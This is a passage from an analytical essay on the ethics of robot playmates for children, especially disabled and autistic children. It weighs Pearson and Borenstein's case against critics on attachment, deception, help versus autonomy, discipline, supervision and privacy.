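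Pearson and Borenstein take the study from a *Popular Science* article and give neither the number of children nor the size of the effect. The boy's remark is striking, but it is only one example. To show that a robot helps children get on with people, researchers would also need to check whether the children still approach people more after the robot is gone.

They take their counter-evidence from the sociologist Sherry Turkle's book *Alone Together*. One child felt hurt because she thought a malfunctioning robot disliked her and was refusing to talk. A 17-year-old said he would prefer a robot's undivided attention to his father's, which was always split between him and a phone. Pearson and Borenstein count the second case in the robot's favour, but it could equally support Turkle's worry that people will use machines as a "technological fix" for troubled relationships, since a robot would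 not resolve the boy's complaint about his father.

Both sets of evidence are anecdotal, and both concern social robots. More systematic work shows that children readily treat such robots as companions, but not that they care less for people as a result. The Sharkeys describe a study in which a humanoid robot spent five months in a day-care centre with children aged ten to 24 months. The children hugged it, looked after it and, according to the researchers, came to treat it as a peer. The Sharkeys point out that robot researchers often use words such as "bonding" more loosely than attachment theorists do. A toddler who regularly hugs a robot may still go to a parent for comfort.

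Not all children take to robots, either. Haglund and Aldemir (2025), in *Children’s Existential Meaning-Making of Educational Robots*, cite a 2016 study in which 13 of 57 children aged one to six avoided a robot and declined to engage with it. Older children may go beyond being friendly with robots and even confide in them. Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment*, note that children have told humanoid robots sensitive personal information. They see this as both an opportunity to learn how children with language disorders are feeling and an ethical risk. The Sharkeys had warned that a child might confide in a robot friend without realising that an adult could listen. The later evidence supports this warning, though it shows trust in robots rather than a weaker bond with parents.

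### Deception and make-believe

Social robots encourage children to believe that the machines have thoughts and feelings. The Sparrows object to this kind of deception on principle. They argue that most people want to be loved, not just to believe they are. In their view, if an old woman is happier only because she thinks a robot cares about her, her life has not really improved, and whoever set out to deceive her has treated her without respect. The Sharkeys, by contrast, see no harm in the illusion at a funfair or a puppet show, but think it becomes harmful when it draws a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overestimate what the robot can do.

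Pearson and Borenstein reply that the ethics of deception depends on context. People accept it from actors and novelists, and from acquaintances who say they are fine when they are not. It may be unclear whether a robot deceives a child, other people deceive her about the robot, or she deceives herself. They also draw on the historian Johan Huizinga, who held that play involves temporarily entering an altered reality. On this view, a robot might give children more to imagine rather than prevent them from grasping the truth.

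The actor and the novelist are poor comparisons because their audiences know that the work is fiction. Children also know when they are pretending. The Sharkeys quote Harry Cayton, who writes that children playing "let's pretend" games "absolutely know it is pretend". A child with a teddy bear supplies its voice and decides what it thinks, but a robot moves and answers without her, even when nobody else is in the room, so she may take what it does as real.

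Whether a child knows that a robot is not alive depends partly on her age. Haglund and Aldemir report a 2023 study by Goldman and colleagues in which only a few three-year-olds correctly judged that a robot was not alive, and five-year-olds differed significantly from them. This supports the Sharkeys' view for the youngest children, because a child who thinks a robot is alive cannot be knowingly pretending that it is.

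Children's statements about robots can mislead, however. In a 2006 study by Kahn and colleagues, about two-thirds of preschool children attributed mental states to the robotic dog AIBO, but they said very similar things about a stuffed dog, and few people worry that stuffed dogs deceive children. But the children were warier of AIBO and more often acted as though it might respond. Sharkey and Wood similarly argue that adults can treat a thing as alive without believing that it is. One man with dementia plainly enjoyed Paro and told it, "whoever made you was very clever".

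Explaining how a robot works may not be enough to prevent deception. Turkle and colleagues introduced 60 children aged five to 13 to two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When one of them, Kismet, failed to answer, children decided that it was deaf, ill, shy or asleep. The researchers then showed the children how the robots worked, but this did not seem to change the children's views. Controlling a robot may teach a child more. Haglund and Aldemir cite a 2011 study in which children who saw someone operating a robot by remote control were less likely to think it was alive. If so, the assistive play robots that gave Pearson and Borenstein their best evidence should also be the least deceptive, because the child herself makes them move.

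Pearson and Borenstein could have made a stronger reply to the Sparrows by examining what the child gains. The Sparrows' argument applies to benefits that depend on a false belief, such as feeling loved by a machine. A girl who uses a robot to build a tower has really built it, whatever she thinks of the robot. Even with a social robot, she can play a real game of catch and really laugh. The Sparrows accept that people may enjoy robots without any delusion, but they compare this pleasure to having an interesting view from the window and rank it far below human contact. Enjoyment is a large part of what matters in an argument about play. The reply does not extend to friendship, because a robot that cannot care about a lonely child can give her some play but not the affiliation that Nussbaum lists as a separate capability.

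### How far the two sides disagree

The Sharkeys say they have no ethical objection to robots as toys, in therapy or in education. They also accept robots that a distant parent controls to talk to and hug a child in hospital. The Sparrows allow robots that help staff lift people or carry trays, as long as nobody cuts staff or hours as a result. Pearson and Borenstein reject the idea that a robot can replace a parent. Amanda Sharkey later moved even closer to their position. In the article on Paro, she and Wood use Nussbaum's list to argue that the robot seal could give people with dementia more access to several capabilities, including play. They add that someone with nothing else to do might play with it and feel humiliated.

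The remaining disagreement is partly about how families will use robots. Pearson and Borenstein hope that families will use them in moderation, while the Sharkeys expect cheaper and more convincing machines to make moderation harder. In 2010 the Sharkeys thought that robots might hold superficially convincing conversations with young children within five to ten years. Language models have since made such conversation possible in an ordinary toy, which strengthens the Sharkeys' argument. In 2024 the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, called for vigilance and more research on how social robots affect people and their relationships.

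The two sides agree that an hour's play with a robot while a parent is nearby is acceptable and that near-exclusive care by a robot is not, but they also leave a wide range of uses in between unsettled. One example would be a disabled three-year-old who spent five hours a day with a talking robot while her parents worked in the next room. The Sharkeys say they do not know whether the harms of exclusive care lie on a continuum with those of regular short periods. Evers and Farisco suggest judging such a case by the type of care, the setting and the extent of the robot's role, but they do not say how many hours would be too many.

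## What the argument requires of a robot's design and use

Pearson and Borenstein defend only an "appropriately designed" robot, so a good deal depends on what counts as appropriate. They give no list of requirements, but one can reconstruct five from remarks scattered through their article:

- The robot should help the child without taking over.
- It should leave her free to decide how to play.
- It should suit her, and not just a typical child or a typical diagnosis.
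- It should respond to bad behaviour clearly but harmlessly.
- A human carer should stay close at hand.

Their worries about attachment and deception add further limits, including that designers should not manipulate children.

### Help without taking over

Pearson and Borenstein consider a girl with a physical impairment who wants a ball just out of her reach. They ask whether she should have to find her own way of getting it or whether a robot should fetch it at her command, and they favor something between the two. Some frustration is part of normal development, so removing all of it may be unwise, but the robot should keep her from becoming too frustrated and help her deal with the frustration that remains.

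The best robot for the child depends on what she can do and what she is playing. A robot that waits helps her only if she can get the ball some other way, perhaps by hooking it with a stick. If she cannot move her arms, she goes without the ball. If the game was to get the ball, a robot that fetches it ends the game, but if she wants to throw the ball to her brother, fetching it lets her start. A robot that gives partial help might nudge the ball just within her reach, or let her steer its arm and then close the gripper for her. Partial help will often be best, provided someone has correctly judged how far she can reach.

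The worry about too much help has some support. Pearson and Borenstein cite Prazak and colleagues' remark that children became too passive when the PlayROB robot did too much for them. They also draw on vulnerable child syndrome, which they describe as parents protecting a child in ways that hold her back. *Parenting style and the vulnerable child syndrome* (2009), the article they cite, defines the syndrome as parents' belief that an objectively healthy child is at increased risk of dying, together with the behaviour problems that result. According to *Parental perception of child vulnerability and parental competence*, Green and Solnit observed it in families whose children had recovered from serious illnesses. The comparison is loose, because the girl's limitation is real and a robot has no fears about her.

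Sierksma and Brummelman (2025), in *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, tested more directly whether well-meant help can discourage children, though the help came from people and the study did not focus on disabled children. In three experiments in the Netherlands, 619 children aged seven to nine worked on puzzles and then, without asking for help, received the right answer, a hint or nothing. Those who got help felt less competent and liked the task less than those who got none. The effects were modest, and the comparison group may account for some of the difference. In the first experiment, the children who got no help learned that the researcher had decided they didn't need it, which may have pleased them.

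In the experiments, a hint had much the same effect as the full answer, so a robot that helps part of the way is not necessarily better for the child than one that fetches the ball. Whether the child asked for help may matter more. The experiments did not test requested help, but a girl who orders a robot to fetch a ball has at least made a decision, unlike one whose robot fetches it unasked. Pearson and Borenstein's example is the less worrying case, because their robot obeys commands.

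Pearson and Borenstein suggest letting users switch between "active" and "passive" modes. They do not define these, but presumably the user controls the robot in one mode and the robot does the job by itself in the other. They base the idea on Kim, Hazlett and colleagues' *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, a 2010 study of ten adults with spinal cord injuries who learned to pick up everyday objects with a robotic arm over three weekly sessions. Some clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it automatically. The others directed each movement and turn of the gripper. The automatic mode was faster and took fewer commands, but the manual group was slightly more satisfied, averaging 2.19 against 2.00 on a scale from −3 to +3.

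Pearson and Borenstein take this to show that people do not necessarily prefer the automatic mode. But each person used only one mode, so nobody compared the two. With ten people, a gap of 0.19 could easily be chance, and the automatic group scored higher on the questionnaire's self-esteem section. The follow-up interviews are better evidence, because users said they liked being in charge in the manual mode. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues' *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* (2012), a fuller analysis of the study, reports that the manual users improved a lot with practice. By the end, both groups took about the same time, though the automatic mode still took less effort.

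It is uncertain whether any of this applies to children. The adults were 41 on average and had been injured about 17 years earlier, so most could presumably pick things up as children. A child who has never held a toy has to learn what she can do with one while also learning the controls. But the adults were practising chores, which most people want to finish quickly. In play, doing something slowly can be what makes it fun, so children might value control even more than the adults did, as long as they can manage the controls.

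Better controls can make that easier. *Human-centered design and early evaluation of an interface* describes a nonspeaking nine-year-old boy with cerebral palsy who fetched objects by steering a wheeled robot that had an arm. The first version had joysticks and buttons, and he found it hard to remember which did what. His therapist rated the effort at five out of seven for that version and two for the fourth, which put camera views and all the controls on one tablet screen. The boy still steered the robot himself, so the task became easier without the robot taking over any of his decisions. However, he was only one child, and he had also had several sessions of practice by then.

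A robot could also offer more than two modes. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robotic arm towards objects with a joystick while a computer blended their commands with its own:

direction of the arm = α × computer's command + (1 − α) × user's command

At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the computer chooses the direction, although the arm moves only while the user is working the joystick. Higher values of α improved performance but made people feel less in control. In one part of the study, they could set α themselves with a dial. With a similar dial, the girl could start with plenty of help reaching her ball and reduce that help as she improved.

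Pearson and Borenstein refer to "users" switching modes but do not say whether they mean the child or the adult. If the purpose is to develop the child's capability to play, she should control the switch whenever she can understand it, because an adult in a hurry would be tempted to choose the faster mode.

### Free play and the individual child

Pearson and Borenstein base their case for open-ended play partly on the work of the psychologist Laura Berk, who holds that rigidly defined play may limit creativity and that children need chances to use their imagination and practise self-control. Their other support was the finding they wrongly attributed to Poletz and colleagues, but the trials in Austria and Bogotá also suggest that open-ended play is valuable.

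To leave room for free play, a robot has to let a child do things with it that neither its designers nor the child's therapist planned. The boy with the wheeled robot played in this way. When his therapist suggested stacking a cup on a box, he repeatedly pushed the cup off the table and laughed when she pretended to be outraged. He couldn't have made that joke with a robot that stacked the cup for him. In a later session, he ignored the objects she proposed and drove the robot to the toys. Pearson and Borenstein also want children to be able to choose between playing with the robot, with people or with both, so a child must be free to ignore the robot.

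A robot that moves by itself may leave a child less to imagine. Pearson and Borenstein cite a study in which Kahn, Friedman and colleagues watched 80 preschool children play with the robotic dog AIBO and with a stuffed dog. *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, the researchers' 2004 report on the study, records that the children brought the stuffed dog to life 207 times, for instance by hopping it towards a toy, and AIBO only 20 times. These figures count against Pearson and Borenstein's suggestion that robots give children more to imagine, at least for this kind of pretending.

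A robot needs to suit the individual child because, as the roboticist Brian Scassellati warns, designers cannot assume that autistic children will react to it as other children do. Autism also varies so much that even generalisations about autistic children are likely to be wrong. Pearson and Borenstein add the example of loud noises, which many autistic children find very upsetting. A suitable robot would therefore need adjustable sound, speed and controls, and somebody with the time to adjust them. For the same reason, a trial in which one group of autistic children enjoyed a robot is only limited evidence that another autistic child will.

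A robot's appearance is part of the fit too. In 2011 Pearson and Borenstein noted that designers use features such as large eyes to evoke strong emotions in children. Their 2014 article examined such choices at length, including whether robots for children should look or act like humans. The answer probably depends on the kind of robot. A robot playmate may need a face to hold a child's interest. A robotic arm that moves bricks doesn't need one, and a face might encourage the child to think the arm has feelings.

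### When a child kicks the robot

Pearson and Borenstein ask whether a robot should ignore a child who keeps kicking it, tell her off or refuse to play. They think a robot meant to help children learn social norms has to show that breaking those norms has consequences, as a dog or cat does by growling, scratching or biting. Since a robot should never hurt a child on purpose, they want it to be expressive enough to give a clear but harmless signal. They would also let it refuse to play for a set time.

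Stopping play when a child hits the robot suits a social robot better than an assistive play robot. If a robot playmate stops playing, the child can turn to her toys, but if the robot that moves her toys stops working, she may have nothing left to play with. Some disabled children also hit things without meaning to. A child with cerebral palsy may jerk her leg into the robot, and if the robot cannot tell a spasm from a deliberate kick, it will penalise her for her impairment. Unlike a dog's yelp, a robot's whimper gives a false impression of pain. It would be more honest for the robot to stop and play a message explaining that kicks can break it.

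Pearson and Borenstein then ask whether robots might bring out good behaviour without discipline. They cite the AIBO study, in which the children hit, threw or otherwise mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. They suggest that the children may have felt the robot deserved some respect, but concede that the children may simply have been more afraid of it.

The detailed results favour fear over respect as the reason the children held back. Kahn and colleagues counted 143 startled or wary reactions to AIBO and one to the stuffed dog. In interviews, the children gave AIBO no more moral standing than the stuffed dog (63 per cent against 67 per cent) when they answered questions such as whether it was all right to hit it. Respect for the robot should have produced a difference. Fear may not be the whole explanation, since the children were about equally affectionate towards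 both dogs and a soft toy is easier to throw. But a child who holds back because a robot might lunge at her has not learned to be considerate.

Some children mistreat robots. Pearson and Borenstein cite Turkle's account of six-year-old Edward, who told the robot Kismet to "shut up" and stuffed objects into its mouth while ordering it to chew them. They add that some children mistreat their pets, so nobody should assume that children will treat robots better.

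In their 2021 book chapter, Pearson and Borenstein discuss how robots could in principle help children develop virtues by encouraging kind behaviour and discouraging unkind behaviour. Pearson had already described one robot built for this purpose, a South Korean robotic tortoise called Shelly, in *Child-Robot Interaction* (American Scientist, 2020). Shelly lights up and dances when a child pets it gently. If she hits it too hard, it withdraws into its shell and stays still for a while, which is almost exactly the response Pearson and Borenstein proposed in 2011. Pearson thinks robots like Shelly could arguably contribute to moral development. However, a child might learn only that hitting stops the lights. To find out whether she had learned anything more, researchers would have to observe how she treated other children.

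### A human carer close at hand

Each of these requirements calls for judgements that a robot may get wrong, such as whether the girl is enjoying the struggle for her ball or about to cry, and whether a kick was deliberate. A carer who is present can make these judgements. Pearson and Borenstein think that deciding how to respond becomes "fairly complex" when no carer is present, and they conclude that a human carer should stay nearby. They also expect carers to know what reactions the robot is likely to provoke and to step in if the child becomes distressed.

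Constant supervision is hard to reconcile with the promise of relief for exhausted parents. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that a childcare robot is of little use if a busy carer has to watch the child continuously. Borenstein later made a similar point with Howard and Wagner in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics* (2017), which discusses robotic exoskeletons that families can rent for use at home. They call it impractical to believe that a parent will monitor the child constantly, and add that such monitoring might make the technology too burdensome to use.

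They also give a reason to expect parents will watch less than they should. People often trust a machine to do things it cannot do, or take bigger risks because they expect it to protect them. In one experiment, people followed a robot in what seemed to be an emergency, even when it had earlier guided them badly through the building. Some said they thought the robot knew more than they did. Parents might likewise defer to a robot's apparent judgement that a child is fine, especially after months without trouble.

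An adult can stay close without watching every minute. A father could cook or rest on the sofa while his daughter builds a tower with a robot across the room, and go over when she calls. That would be a relief if he used to place every brick for her. But he could not sleep or see a doctor unless another adult took over. A robot that did the laundry would avoid this problem, because it would not be looking after the child. A childcare robot could instead call the father when something went wrong, as the Sharkeys expect commercial models to do. But the family would then be relying on the robot to detect trouble, which is what the nearby adult was there to do.

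### Testing whether a design is appropriate

The phrase "appropriately designed" could make Pearson and Borenstein's conclusion impossible to refute. Whenever a robot made a child passive or unhappy, a defender could reply that its design must have been inappropriate. The requirements prevent this only if people can check them before they know how the child fared. People can check some of them by observing whether a child is able to work the controls, change the game and stop it, and whether the robot reacts to a spasm as if it were a kick. Other requirements are too vague to check, because Pearson and Borenstein do not say how much frustration is too much or how near the carer must be.

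In *Wild Justice*, Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce argue that play makes animals more flexible in their behaviour and better able to learn. Pearson and Borenstein suggest one test of whether a robot is well designed: whether playing with it has similar effects. Researchers could measure that, given enough time and a comparison group. But the test covers only the usefulness of play, and Pearson and Borenstein also hold that play is good in itself. A robot might pass by drilling a child in new skills, or fail despite delighting a dying child. Researchers would also need a measure of playfulness, like the one Rios and colleagues used in Bogotá.

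More recent guidance from Panelli and colleagues, on play activities with autistic children, is more specific in places. They recommend adjustable difficulty, a match with what the child can comfortably see and hear, and definite roles for the adults. Designers should then check whether the child uses her new skills when the robot is absent, which is a more precise test than any in the 2011 article. However, designers begin this procedure by choosing a skill to teach, and Panelli and colleagues distinguish such "play-like" activities from genuine play.

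Eggers and Sievers (2026), in *Yeah, I Can Play That*, come closer to Pearson and Borenstein. They took the humanoid robot Pepper to a day-care centre in Lübeck to make music with children aged three to six. Their principles say that a robot should not hold children to a standard course of development, and that children should keep their choices, including the choice to withdraw. Staff should be able to understand and control the robot, and it should support their relationships with the children, not replace them. Kindergartens should use robots only when human experts monitor them. But Eggers and Sievers adopted these principles before the visits, and the two visits so far have yielded only exploratory observations. Their agreement with Pearson and Borenstein therefore shows that people who think about such robots share certain values, not that robots designed this way help children more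 than others do.

Eggers and Sievers also require robots to collect as little data as possible. Pearson and Borenstein did not discuss privacy in 2011, although the Sharkeys had raised it the year before. Pearson later discussed it at length in American Scientist. Her examples include a doll that Germany banned in 2017 as an illegal eavesdropping device and a breach that exposed two million voice recordings of children and their parents. Limiting data collection makes it harder to suit a robot to the individual child, because a robot that adjusts its help to what a disabled girl can do has to store information about her abilities. Her therapist may also have good reason to look at that information. Keeping the records in the robot itself, rather than on the manufacturer's servers, would reduce the privacy risk while still letting the robot adjust to her.
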